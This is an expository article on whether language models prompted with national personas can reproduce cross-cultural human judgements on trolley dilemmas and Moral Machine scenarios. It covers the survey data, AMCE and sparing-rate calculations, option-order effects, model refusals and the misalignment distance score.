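# Can simulated agents reproduce cross-cultural moral judgements on trolley problems?

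## Trolley problems, simulated respondents and what it means to reproduce a judgement

A trolley problem is a dilemma in which some people will die unless someone acts in a way that kills fewer others. Philosophers have used such cases since the 1960s to test moral principles, and psychologists later used them to study what ordinary people judge and why. More recently, researchers have begun asking language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to answer them as a person from a particular country would. They then compare the answers with surveys of real people.

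Suppose a researcher describes a runaway trolley to a 40-year-old schoolteacher in Japan. The trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander could divert it onto a side track, where it would kill one. She says the bystander should not divert it. The researcher then gives a language model the same description, tells it to answer as a 40-year-old schoolteacher in Japan, and gets the same answer.

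That match is weak evidence, because the question has two possible answers and a coin flip would have matched her half the time. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports that 81% of website visitors given this case chose to divert the trolley in the average country. A program that always answered "divert" would match about four in five people there without any information about them. Distinguishing an accurate simulation from a lucky guess requires testing many people, in several countries, on more than one version of the dilemma.

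### The switch, the loop and the footbridge

The trolley problem began as a side argument in a paper on abortion. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, examined the thesis that one may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect even though one may not aim at it as an end or a means. She compared two people who can each save five lives at the cost of one. The driver of a runaway tram can steer from a track with five workmen to a track with one. A judge can stop a mob from killing five hostages by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Foot assumed that we approve of the driver and recoil from the judge. The doctrine explains the difference, because the driver would be glad if the man on the track survived, whereas the judge's plan requires the innocent man's death.

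Foot preferred another explanation. The driver will injure someone whatever he does, so he should injure as few as he can. The judge would injure one man to help others, and the duty not to injure is generally stricter than the duty to help.

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who gave the trolley problem its name in 1976, challenged Foot's principle by changing who controls the trolley. The course notes *Thomson's Other Method of Trolley Cases* quote her case of Frank, a passenger whose driver has just died. If Frank does nothing, he only fails to help the five, so Foot's principle implies that he should not turn the trolley. But Thomson assumed that anyone who thinks the driver may turn it will think Frank may too. In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) then gave the choice to a bystander at a switch beside the track, the case psychologists call Switch.

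Thomson compared Switch with two other cases. In Loop, the side track curves back toward the five, so the diverted trolley would still reach them if the one person's body did not stop it. In Footbridge, the only way to stop the trolley is to shove a heavy man off a bridge into its path. To test whether a plan uses the one person, she imagines that he vanishes just before anyone acts. The bystander could still save the five in Switch, but not in Loop or Footbridge. Thomson nevertheless thought it permissible to turn the trolley in Loop, since a bit of extra track could hardly make a major moral difference. She concluded that using someone as a means does not distinguish the impermissible cases from the permissible ones. She proposed instead that the bystander at the switch redirects an existing threat by a method that violates nobody's rights, whereas shoving a man violates his rights even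 if he comes to no harm.

Thomson later abandoned this view. Kamm (2024) discusses her paper "Turning the Trolley" (2008), according to which the difference between killing and letting die may make the problem disappear after all. Thomson framed the cases and then changed her mind about them, so there is no agreed set of correct answers. The course notes distinguish the question of whether someone may turn the trolley from the psychological question of what leads people to judge that he may. A simulation of human respondents addresses the psychological question, so its standard is what people do judge, whether or not they are right.

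In Footbridge, unlike in Switch, the man's death is a means and the agent pushes him. Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009), in *Pushing Moral Buttons*, separated these two factors. They defined personal force as force that comes from the agent's own muscles and directly strikes the victim, as in a push with the hands or a pole. Dropping someone through a trap door does not count, because gravity moves the victim. People in New York and Boston, given different versions of Footbridge, rated a push with a pole about as badly as a push with the hands. They rated opening a trap door with a switch as more acceptable than using the pole, by 0.4 of a standard deviation, and the switch's distance from the victim made no difference.

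A second experiment, with 366 people, varied personal force and intention independently. Ratings dropped markedly only when the agent deliberately pushed someone as a necessary step in the rescue. Participants rated knocking a man off a bridge as a side effect of running to the switch no worse than Loop. They also rated Loop no worse than a version in which a heavy weight behind the victim stopped the trolley, so that his death was only a side effect.

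With 70,000 participants, Awad and colleagues could detect smaller differences, and they did find a modest gap between Switch and Loop. The table gives their country-level averages.

| Case | The one person's death is | Personal force | Would sacrifice the one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | a side effect | no | 81% |
| Loop | a means, though some people see a side effect | no | 72% |
| Footbridge | a means | yes | 51% |

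The order was the same in all 42 countries. The figure for Footbridge is surprisingly high, given that everyone Thomson asked said it would be wrong to push. Awad and colleagues point to evidence that younger generations accept the sacrifice more readily, and to their own sample, which leaned heavily toward young, educated men. They also asked what a man in the picture should do, whereas Greene and colleagues asked whether the act was morally acceptable. A simulation can only reproduce how particular people answer a particular question, so a model that repeated the textbook finding, that most people refuse to push, would match the older studies but not this one.

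These 70,000 responses came from a side feature of the Moral Machine, a website better known for its main experiment, which collected about 40 million choices on whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The dilemmas in that experiment vary who is in the car's path: young or old people, men or women, more people or fewer, humans or pets. The way of killing hardly varies, since the car either stays on course or swerves. In Switch, Loop and Footbridge, the victims stay roughly the same and what the decision-maker does to them varies. Reproducing human judgements on one kind of dilemma is therefore weak evidence that simulated agents can reproduce them on the other.

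### How a language model answers as someone else

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, given the text so far. The pieces, called tokens, are words or parts of words. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous collection of documents and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that really came next more probable. The textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*, gives the quantity that this training maximises:

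L = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

Here uᵢ is the token at position i, k is the number of earlier tokens the model uses, and Θ denotes the parameters. This stage produces a base model, which continues documents and answers a question only if an answer is a likely continuation.

Many documents contain people, so to continue an interview well, a model has to produce something like what the speaker would say next. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) call the characters that a model can therefore simulate "personas". In one example, a base model completes a story about David, whose former colleague wants him to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. In the completion, he writes her a lukewarm reference. The completion is plausible because it fits David's motives, regardless of whether other people would approve of them.

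Most people never use a base model. Developers train it further on dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant, adjusting its parameters to make the Assistant's replies more helpful and less harmful. One stage, preference training, uses choices between alternative answers. Marks and colleagues argue that the extra training mostly refines one of the many personas that pretraining made available, though they are unsure how complete this account is. *The persona selection model*, a shorter statement of the theory by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raises the possibility that longer training of this kind will make future models less persona-like.

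*The Assistant Axis* (2026) compared the internal activity of several models as they played different roles, and found that the roles varied mainly along a direction running roughly from the Assistant, the models' default character, to the other characters. Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from the Assistant end during a conversation with a simulated user in emotional distress. This is some evidence that models tend strongly towards their default character, but that context can move them away from it.

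A persona prompt is text written to supply such a context. It tells the model whom to answer as, for example by giving a country, an age and a religion. It changes only the text that the prediction depends on, not the model's parameters, so the researcher samples from P(answer | persona, dilemma) instead of P(answer | dilemma). With a base model, the persona prompt might be the opening of an interview transcript. With an assistant model, it is usually an instruction, and the reply comes from the Assistant playing, for example, a schoolteacher in Japan.

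This can go wrong at either stage of training. The documents may include little by people like her. Van Duijn and colleagues note that most training datasets are in English and that models tend to favour Western perspectives. The later training may also have given the Assistant habits, such as reluctance to endorse any killing, that persist in every role it plays. A wrong answer alone does not show which of these caused it.

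A simulated respondent is a model given one persona prompt and one dilemma. A panel is several simulated respondents for the same country, whose answers the researcher combines much as a pollster combines interviews. Panel members do not see each other's answers, but in a discussion, software passes each reply to the other participants and prompts them for a new one. Van Duijn and colleagues define an agent as something that acts, observes the effect and adapts. By that definition, a participant in a discussion is an agent, but a simulated respondent that answers once is not. Agreement among ten separate answers is a different kind of convergence from agreement among ten agents after they have talked, so it matters which setup an experiment used.

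### Four levels of reproduction

A simulation can match human judgements at four levels, and success at one does not guarantee success at another.

Direction is which way a preference goes. Awad and colleagues found that in every country they studied, more people would divert the trolley in Switch than would push the man in Footbridge. A model can therefore get the direction right without any information about a particular country. Average strength is the size of the preference across all countries combined. A model that diverted the trolley in 81% of cases but pushed the man in only 5% would get the direction right but make the gap much too large.

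Between-country differences are differences in the average judgement from one country to another. Footbridge is a harder test than Loop of whether simulated agents can reproduce these differences, because the gap between Loop and Footbridge varied across countries, while the gap between Switch and Loop was fairly uniform. Within-country spread is how much people in one country disagree with each other.

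A simulation can look excellent and still lose most of what makes a survey cross-cultural. In an invented example of this, four people in each of two countries rate how acceptable it is to divert the trolley, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable), with 5 as neutral. Four simulated respondents per country do the same.

| | Country A | Country B | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
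| People | 9, 9, 7, 7 (mean 8) | 8, 8, 4, 4 (mean 6) | 7 |
| Simulated respondents | 7, 7, 7, 7 (mean 7) | 7, 7, 7, 7 (mean 7) | 7 |

In both countries, the simulated respondents lean toward diverting the trolley, as the real ones do. The overall average strength of their judgements is also exactly right, so a score based on that average would be perfect. But the simulation loses the two-point difference between the countries and all disagreement within them. Half the people in Country B think it is wrong to divert the trolley, while none of their simulated counterparts do.

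An error in average strength can be much less damaging. If every simulated rating were two points below the true human rating, the average would be too low and Country B would appear to lean the wrong way, but the difference between the countries and the spread within each would be correct. Adding two points to every rating would fix the error, whereas no such correction can recover a disagreement from eight identical answers.

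Many trolley surveys ask a yes-or-no question, so the share of people who say yes determines how much the answers vary. If a fraction p of a country's respondents say yes, the variance of their answers is p(1 − p), which is largest when the country splits evenly. If 51% of respondents favour pushing the man, a model that always gives the majority answer will show all of them in favour.

All four levels describe populations, so none of them requires the model to be right about the schoolteacher herself. A panel could have the right number of Japanese respondents who object to diverting the trolley, but attach the objections to the wrong people. That mistake wouldn't affect an estimate of national opinion, but it would make claims about what Japanese teachers think, or how older people there differ from younger ones, unreliable.

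## What people in different countries judge

Testing a simulation at these four levels requires answers to the same questions from real people in many countries. Three large studies provide them. Two used the Moral Machine website, one for dilemmas about self-driving cars and one for the classic trolley cases. The third repeated Greene and colleagues' American experiments in 45 countries.

### The Moral Machine's nine attributes

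*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.6 million decisions that about 2.3 million visitors to its website made between June 2016 and December 2017. Each dilemma showed two pictures, one of a self-driving car staying on course and one of it swerving, with different characters dying in each. Visitors answered the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on the outcome they preferred.

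Each session had 13 dilemmas. One was entirely random, and the other 12 included two for each of six attributes of the characters: species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The software also randomised which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. This produced about 26 million possible dilemmas.

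An age dilemma may ask people to choose between a boy and an old man, a boy and an adult man, or an adult man and an old man, so "the young" include adults when the alternative is an old person. Asking a model to choose between "a young person" and "an old person" is therefore a different test from the one people took. For social status, the main analysis compares only executives with homeless people.

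### How to calculate an AMCE

Awad and colleagues summarised the choices with the average marginal component effect (AMCE). This is how much changing one attribute of the characters changes the chance that people spare them, averaged over all other attributes. For age:

AMCE = P(people spare the group | young) − P(people spare the group | old)

Suppose visitors face 100 dilemmas, each with a young group on one side and a matching old group on the other, and they spare the young in 70 and the old in 30. The sparing rate of the young is 0.70, and the AMCE is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. Because exactly one group survives each dilemma, the sparing rates of the young and the old add up to 1, so the AMCE is twice the sparing rate of the young minus 1. Choosing at random would give a sparing rate of 0.50 and an AMCE of 0. The worldwide AMCE for age was 0.49, so visitors spared the young about 75% of the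 time.

Subtraction works because the software randomised the other attributes, so young groups were no more likely than old ones to be crossing legally. Awad and colleagues reweighted the dilemmas or left some out where the design made some combinations more common than others. For example, passengers cannot cross a road illegally, so they compared passengers with pedestrians using only dilemmas without crossing signals.

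An AMCE also depends on which groups are paired in the dilemmas. Awad and colleagues note in their supplement that adding dilemmas between similar groups, weighted equally with the existing ones, would roughly halve the effect of attributes such as age. In the example above, if two young groups or two old groups faced each other, each group would survive half the time. Including these dilemmas would lower the average survival rate of the young to 0.60 and raise that of the old to 0.40. The AMCE would fall to 0.20 without any change in people's judgements.

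Some later papers on language models call the sparing rate an AMCE. Anyone who mistook a sparing rate of 0.70 for a true AMCE would conclude that people spare the young 85% of the time instead of 70%. The quickest way to tell the two measures apart is by the value that means indifference, which is 0 for an AMCE and 0.50 for a sparing rate.

### Shared preferences and three clusters

The strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. One of the weakest was for letting the car stay on course, with an AMCE of 0.06. Awad and colleagues also calculated AMCEs for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. The table gives the approximate range across those countries and the sparing rates that follow from it.

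| People tend to favour | AMCE across countries | Sparing rate |
|---|---|---|
| humans over pets | 0.3 to 0.7 | 65–85% |
| more lives over fewer | 0.4 to 0.6 | 70–80% |
| the young over the old | 0.4 to 0.6 | 70–80% |
| higher over lower status | 0.2 to 0.5 | 60–75% |
| legal over illegal crossers | 0.25 to 0.45 | 63–73% |
| women over men | 0 to 0.3 | 50–65% |
| the fit over the large | 0.05 to 0.25 | 53–63% |
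| pedestrians over passengers | 0 to 0.2 | 50–60% |
| staying on course over swerving | 0 to 0.09 | 50–55% |

Awad and colleagues standardised the nine AMCEs, expressing each as a number of standard deviations above or below the average country. An algorithm then merged similar countries step by step into three large clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin American countries, France and some places with French influence.

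The clusters differ most visibly on age and status. The preference for sparing the young and people of higher status is much weaker in Eastern countries and much stronger in Southern ones. Southern countries also have a weaker preference for humans over pets than the others do, and a stronger preference for women and fit people. The preferences for pedestrians and for people who cross legally hardly differ between clusters.

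Standardising gives every attribute the same weight, so a difference of a few hundredths in the preference for staying on course can count as much as a far larger difference in the preference for humans. The clusters are therefore a better guide to which countries resemble each other than to how much they differ. They also only partly match the Inglehart–Welzel map, which sorts countries into nine groups by their cultural values. Awad and colleagues divided the countries into nine clusters and paired these with the map's groups. The best pairing agreed for 54% of countries, well above what random groupings achieved, but one cluster put Brazil with Poland and Russia.

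Some differences between countries correlate with their economies, institutions and cultures. The preference for sparing people of higher status is stronger where incomes are more unequal, and the preference for sparing pedestrians who cross legally is stronger where the rule of law is stronger. People in individualistic cultures have a stronger preference for sparing the larger group, and people in collectivistic cultures have a weaker preference for sparing the young. Awad and colleagues do not claim to have found the causes of these correlations.

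Among 492,921 visitors who completed a survey, age, gender, education, income, politics and religion had no sizeable effect on any of the nine preferences. None of these characteristics split people into groups with opposite preferences. Adding a person's income and religion to a persona prompt that already gives their country would therefore capture little additional variation in real people's judgements, at least on these dilemmas.

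### The trolley cases in 42 countries

The three classic trolley cases ranked in the same order of approval in every country that Awad and colleagues studied in 2020, but the levels of approval varied widely. The Max Planck Society's *Sacrifice one person in order to save five?* (2020) reports that 82% of participants in Germany would divert the trolley in Switch, compared with 58% in China. In Footbridge, it reports that 66% in Vietnam would push the man, compared with 49% in Germany and 32% in China.

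In *Revisiting the Trolley Problem for AI*, Hatemo, Weickhardt and colleagues calculated approval rates for six countries from the same dataset, counting only people who answered in their country's main language.

| Country | Switch | Loop | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 86.3% | 79.4% | 55.2% |
| Brazil | 84.3% | 73.1% | 53.8% |
| France | 90.5% | 81.3% | 46.3% |
| Germany | 85.0% | 78.2% | 46.0% |
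| Russia | 81.0% | 76.3% | 42.6% |
| Spain | 86.2% | 80.0% | 46.3% |

A single scale of willingness to sacrifice cannot describe these countries. France has the highest approval in Switch, but its approval drops by 44 points in Footbridge, compared with 31 points in the United States. A simulation that made every answer from a country slightly more or less favourable to sacrifice would not reproduce this difference.

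The contrast between East and West is not simple. Earlier studies often compared the United States with China or Japan, which probably exaggerated the gap. Awad and colleagues point out that people in the United States are among the most willing in the West to sacrifice one person to save others, while people in China and Japan are among the least willing in the East.

Awad and colleagues looked for an explanation in relational mobility, how easily people in a society can form new relationships. Across 23 countries, it correlated with approval of the sacrifice at 0.67 in Switch, 0.56 in Loop and 0.64 in Footbridge. The association held after they controlled for individualism, national income and religiosity. They suggest that people who endorse the sacrifice seem less trustworthy to others, which hurts them more where new friends are hard to find. This explanation remains a conjecture, partly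 because researchers had shown this loss of trust only in Western societies.

### Personal force and intention in 45 countries

Neither Moral Machine study can separate the effects of personal force and intention. Bago, Kovacs and colleagues addressed this in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (2022) by repeating the experiments of Greene and colleagues in 45 countries. More than 27,000 people took part, according to *Would you sacrifice a human to save five others?*, an article from the Hungarian university ELTE. In the dilemmas, the man's body can stop the trolley because of his heavy backpack, not his size.

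Participants in the Western, Eastern and Southern clusters all judged the sacrifice less acceptable when it required personal force. In the United States and the Western cluster, Bago and colleagues also found an interaction between force and intention, meaning that force mattered more when the victim's death was a means than when it was a side effect. The evidence for this interaction in the Eastern and Southern clusters was inconclusive and depended on which participants they excluded.

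A simulation that shows an effect of personal force in every country would agree with these data, but one that also shows the interaction equally everywhere would go beyond them. The researchers said even the personal force effect "is only universal to the cultures we tested", as quoted in IFLScience's *People react to the trolley problem the same way across the planet*.

*Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments* (Arutyunova, Alexandrov and Hauser, 2016), a smaller study, found a similar pattern. It compared Russians with people from the United States, Britain and Canada, 659 participants in all. Both groups judged harm caused by action to be worse than harm caused by omission, harm used as a means worse than harm as a side effect, and harm involving physical contact worse than harm without it.

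Bago and colleagues found no strong association between individualism or collectivism and these judgements, whereas individualism did predict some preferences in the Moral Machine. The results need not conflict, because preferring to save more lives in a car crash is different from accepting that someone be pushed to their death. Karl Landsteiner University summarised the study in *Moral dilemma is solved similarly worldwide* (2022), reporting that the most common response, diverting the trolley, was largely the same regardless of culture. That is compatible with the gap between 82% in Germany and 58% in China, since both are majorities.

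### How much can a simulation gain by knowing the country?

On most Moral Machine attributes, the preference that countries share is much larger than the differences between them. In age dilemmas, for example, the best way to predict a person's answer is to always guess "spare the young", which is correct about 75% of the time. The expected rate ranges from about 70% to 80% depending on the country, but the best guess is the same in each, so knowing the country does not increase the number of correct guesses.

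Knowing the country helps a little in estimating the rate itself. For age, the worldwide rate is within about five points of nearly every country's rate, while a guess of 50% would be off by about 25 points. For species, the worldwide rate is off by up to about ten points.

Footbridge is different because the majority view can change from one country to another. In an exaggerated example, half of all countries resemble China, at 32%, and half resemble Vietnam, at 66%. The overall rate would be 49%, so someone guessing a person's answer without knowing their country would be right at most 51% of the time. Knowing the country would raise that to 67%. Country would explain about 12% of the variance in individual answers (0.17² ÷ (0.49 × 0.51)), so even in Footbridge most disagreement is between people in the same country. The same calculation for age, with half the countries at 70% and half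 at 80%, gives about 1%.

Some of the measured difference between countries is also noise. If 100 people in a small country each complete one session, they answer 200 age dilemmas, and the margin of error on a sparing rate of 75% is about six points either way. That is as large as the distance from the worldwide average to either end of the range, so the true differences in age preference may be smaller than the measured ones. With the 200 participants that Awad and colleagues required for the trolley cases, the margin is about seven points, much smaller than the 34-point difference between China and Vietnam.

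A model that ignores the country can therefore come close to the human data on the main Moral Machine dilemmas, including on distance measures such as the misalignment score. To show that a persona prompt adds information about a country, researchers need to test whether the model matches that country's answers better than a single worldwide answer does, preferably on cases like Footbridge.

### Objections to the human data

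The participants in both Moral Machine studies were volunteers who found a popular website. In the trolley study, 75% of those who completed the survey were men, 75% were younger than 32 and 73% had been to college. They also leaned left and were mostly not very religious. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is unrepresentative, but say that nobody had tried to collect such judgements from nationally representative samples in 42 countries.

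In a partial test of the main experiment, the American respondents were reweighted to match census figures for age, gender, income and education. The effects kept their direction and order, except for the weak preference for pedestrians. This supports the estimates of the shared preferences, but it assumes that a young woman who visits the site resembles one who does not, and the adjustment was made only for the United States. If the site attracted different kinds of people in each country, some apparent national differences could be due to who volunteered.

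That possibility has some support. Among the volunteers in the table above, Russians approved of the sacrifice less than Americans in all three cases, by 3 to 13 points. But Awad and colleagues cite an earlier survey by Ahlenius and Tännsjö, with random samples of 1,000 people, that did not find Russians less willing than Americans. It did find Chinese participants less willing than either, so the low Chinese figures are better supported.

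Language may also have skewed the results. Bilingual native speakers translated the Moral Machine from English into nine languages, and others translated the text back as a check. The main experiment relied largely on pictures, and the same three clusters appeared when Awad and colleagues kept only answers from people who had not opened the written descriptions. But the trolley cases always came with text, and the site offered no Polish, Turkish, Italian or Dutch. Participants who spoke those languages had to read the dilemma in a foreign language, so they were probably less typical of their compatriots.

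The studies also use country as a stand-in for culture. The website located visitors by their internet address, so a Brazilian student in Berlin counted as German. Hatemo and colleagues warn against treating residence as cultural orientation, so they filtered by language. Their German figures are 85% for Switch and 46% for Footbridge, while the Max Planck Society reports 82% and 49%. The choice of whom to count therefore seems able to move a national figure by about three points. Awad and colleagues defend using countries by pointing out that the more a country differs culturally from the United States, the more its Moral Machine preferences differ too, with a correlation of 0.49. This is good evidence that country reflects culture, though far from perfectly.

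Forced choices hide views that fit neither option. The Moral Machine didn't let visitors choose to treat everyone alike, although Germany's ethics commission on automated driving took that position in 2017 when it rejected distinctions by personal features such as age. A visitor who agreed with the commission might ignore the characters and always keep the car on course. Because the software randomised which group was in the way, that visitor would spare the young about half the time, just like someone with no opinion. A country's sparing rate of 70% could also mean either that 70% of people always spare the young or that everyone does so 70% of the time. Bago and colleagues used a rating scale instead, but IFLScience notes that it may be too simple to capture the full range of moral judgement.

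Finally, the outcomes in the Moral Machine are certain. Everyone in the car's path dies, and the car never mistakes an adult for a child. A real car might have to weigh a 90% risk of killing an old man against a 20% risk of killing a child, and we can't infer from a choice between certain deaths at what odds a person would switch. Awad and colleagues concede that such certainty is technologically unrealistic, but say they needed it to keep the experiment manageable. It is a bigger problem for a carmaker using the data than for a test of simulation, as long as the model also treats the outcomes as certain. If the model's answer depends on the chance that a pedestrian will jump aside, it is answering a different question from the one people faced.

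## How a model's judgement is elicited and scored against people's

People's answers to the Moral Machine are summarized as sparing rates. For example, people spared the young in 75% of age dilemmas. To compare a language model with people, researchers have to convert its output into the same kind of rate. How they convert it can change a rate by more than most countries differ from each other.

### From a dilemma to a sparing rate

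*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) rewrites the Moral Machine's pictures as text. Its dataset, MultiTP, has 460 dilemmas in each of 107 languages. In one, a self-driving car's brakes fail and either a boy or an elderly man will die. The prompt lists the two as bullet points, and the model chooses which one the car should save. The prompt omits who dies if the car stays on course, because the models reacted to the word "swerving" itself. It also leaves out passengers and crossing signals, so six of the Moral Machine's nine attributes remain: species, gender, fitness, status, age and number of lives.

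There are two common ways to read the answer. One is to let the model write text and look for its choice. Jin and colleagues did this with the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, at zero, so that each model always wrote what it rated most probable. The other is to label the options A and B and read the model's numerical score for each letter, called a logit. Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, did this for 20 countries. The difference between the two logits gives a probability:

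P(spare the boy) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

Here g is the boy's logit minus the elderly man's, and T is the temperature. If g is 2 and T is 1, the model spares the boy with probability 0.88. At temperature zero, it spares him every time. Over 50 such dilemmas, a researcher would record a sparing rate of 100% from the answers at temperature zero and 88% from the probabilities. Sampling many answers at a temperature of 1 would also give about 88%. This requires more model calls, but it works when a developer does not disclose the logits.

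The sparing rate for an attribute is the average over its dilemmas. Dao-Sy and colleagues used 310 dilemmas per country, about 50 per attribute, and converted the human AMCEs to sparing rates. They also removed some dilemmas from MultiTP's number-of-lives category that set a pregnant woman against another woman, since both groups are the same size.

Averaging can hide differences between a model's judgements and people's. Suppose people spare the young in 75% of cases, whether the alternative is an adult or an elderly person. A model that always spares a boy over an elderly man, but chooses at random between a boy and an adult man, could have the same average. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which compares how models and people allocate organs, reports the related problem that models can look aligned in clear cases but diverge sharply in contested ones.

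### Option order

A model may favour an option because of its position or its label. Suppose the boy's lead over the elderly man is 0.5 when the prompt lists the boy first and 1.5 when it lists him second. Averaging the two leads cancels the model's 0.5 preference for the second position and leaves its preference for the boy, which is 1.0, or a probability of 0.73. Both MultiTP studies therefore show every dilemma in both orders.

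The effect of option order depends on the model and the format. Jin and colleagues found that GPT-3 kept its choice in 87% of dilemmas when they swapped the options, and GPT-4o Mini in 99.5%. Dao-Sy and colleagues found that about 28% of decisions flipped in a test of Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, on three countries. Lettered options may partly explain the higher rate, since Jin and colleagues used unlabelled bullet points. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) put 25 US census questions to 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and Llama 3. The models leaned towards the answer labelled "A" even when it was not listed first.

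The order of the answer options can change a model's answers more than the group differences a simulation is meant to capture. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), a model answered opinion questions as American liberals and conservatives. On a scale from 0 to 1, reversing the options moved the average answer from 0.48 to 0.26 for liberals and from 0.44 to 0.27 for conservatives. The two groups differed by only 0.04 in the original order and 0.01 in the reversed order.

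Showing the options in both orders corrects the average but does not create a preference where the model has none. A model that always picks the first option will spare each side half the time, as will one that is indifferent. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues saw this on a large scale. Once they randomised the order, the models' answers moved towards an even split across the options, whatever the question.

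### Refusals

Some models refuse to choose who should die. Jin and colleagues report that GPT-3 refused in 12.1% of cases and newer models much more often. The models answered readily when the choice was between humans and animals or between different numbers of lives, but avoided topics such as gender. Refusals therefore remove the most data on the most sensitive judgements.

In an invented example, a model faces 100 dilemmas between sparing women and sparing men. It refuses to answer 60 and spares the women in 30 of the other 40. Dropping the refusals gives a sparing rate of 75% for women, while counting each refusal as an even split gives 60%. If the model had answered all 100, the rate could have been anywhere from 30% to 90%. A sparing rate is therefore hard to interpret without the refusal rate for the same attribute.

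Reading probabilities hides refusals, because researchers usually rescale the probabilities of A and B to add up to 1. If a model gives 3% to A, 1% to B and most of the rest to the opening words of a refusal, the record will show a 75% preference for A. The human data don't help decide how to score refusals, because the Moral Machine gave visitors only two outcomes to click on.

### Three different questions

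Researchers can ask a model at least three questions about the same dilemma, and each calls for a different comparison.

| Question | What the answer is | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| What should the car do? | the model's default judgement | any population, to see whose views it resembles |
| What would people in Japan choose? | a prediction about a population | Japan's sparing rates |
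| You are a teacher in Japan. What do you choose? | a role the model plays | similar people's answers, or Japan's rates if a panel answers |

MultiTP uses the first question in many languages. It measures which people a model's own judgements resemble, not how well the model can imitate them. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, used the third and found that changing a model's persona shifted its decisions more than people's decisions vary with the same characteristics.

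The clearest evidence that the wording matters comes from a different dilemma. In *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), someone witnesses a fraud, burglary or assault, at one of four levels of severity, committed by anyone from a stranger to a family member. Six models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, answered three questions about each case: whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and whether "you" report it.

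On average, the models said that reporting was right in more than 90% of cases and that they would do it themselves in more than 90%, but they predicted that people would do so in only about half. The predictions also depended much more on the relationship to the offender. For example, when a best friend was burgling a house, o3-mini answered that it is right to report him but that people do not. Treating the models' own decisions as a simulation of human behaviour would therefore give a very different result from asking them to predict what people would do.

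It is less clear which result is closer to the truth. As a check, four annotators judged 80 of the cases, and their answers correlated strongly with the models' predictions. But they judged whether each case should be reported, not whether people would report it. The prompts were also in English and named no country. The gap may also depend on training. One of four versions of OLMo, an open model, predicted that people would report more often (75%) than it called reporting right (58%).

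The wording of the question can also affect how often a model gives a usable answer. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave one more than 99% of the time for the first two questions, but only 82% of the time when asked what it would do itself. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* attributes unusable answers mainly to technical failures, but such failures should have affected all three questions about equally.

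Visitors to the Moral Machine said what a car should do, not what they would do at the wheel. Researchers who want a model to predict the Japanese answers should therefore ask it what people in Japan would say the car should do. If they asked how Japanese drivers behave, the model would be predicting something the survey never measured.

### The misalignment score

Once a model has six sparing rates, Jin and colleagues compare them with the human rates using the misalignment score. This is the Euclidean, or straight-line, distance between the two lists of numbers:

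Misalignment = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₆ − h₆)²]

Here m₁ to m₆ are the model's rates and h₁ to h₆ are people's. A perfect match scores 0. The highest possible score is √6, or about 2.45, but a model could reach it only if people were unanimous on every attribute. A score of 0.6 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.24 per attribute. Squaring gives large errors extra weight, so a large error on one attribute can account for most of the total.

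In this invented example, the first row gives people's sparing rates, and the others give three simple rules that someone could follow without reading the dilemma closely.

| | Humans | Women | The fit | Higher status | The young | More lives | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Always pick the majority side | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
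| Flip a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Pick the majority side 68% of the time | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The coin-flipper's errors are 0.30, 0.06, 0.08, 0.17, 0.22 and 0.25. Their squares add up to 0.24, and the square root of that is 0.49. Although its answers are random, the coin-flipper scores better than a model that gets the direction of every preference right. On any single attribute, a coin flip is closer to people's answers than an all-or-nothing answer is whenever fewer than 75% of people agree, which is the case for most attributes in most countries in the Moral Machine.

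The score can reasonably be defended because a simulation should reproduce the disagreement among people, and a model that always picks the majority side does not. Jin and colleagues criticise GPT-4o Mini on these grounds, since it always spared humans over animals. But some of that uniformity may come from their method, because a temperature of zero turns even a slight preference into the same answer every time. The score also does not distinguish a model that reproduces human disagreement from one that is merely unsure, or from one whose refusals were counted as even splits.

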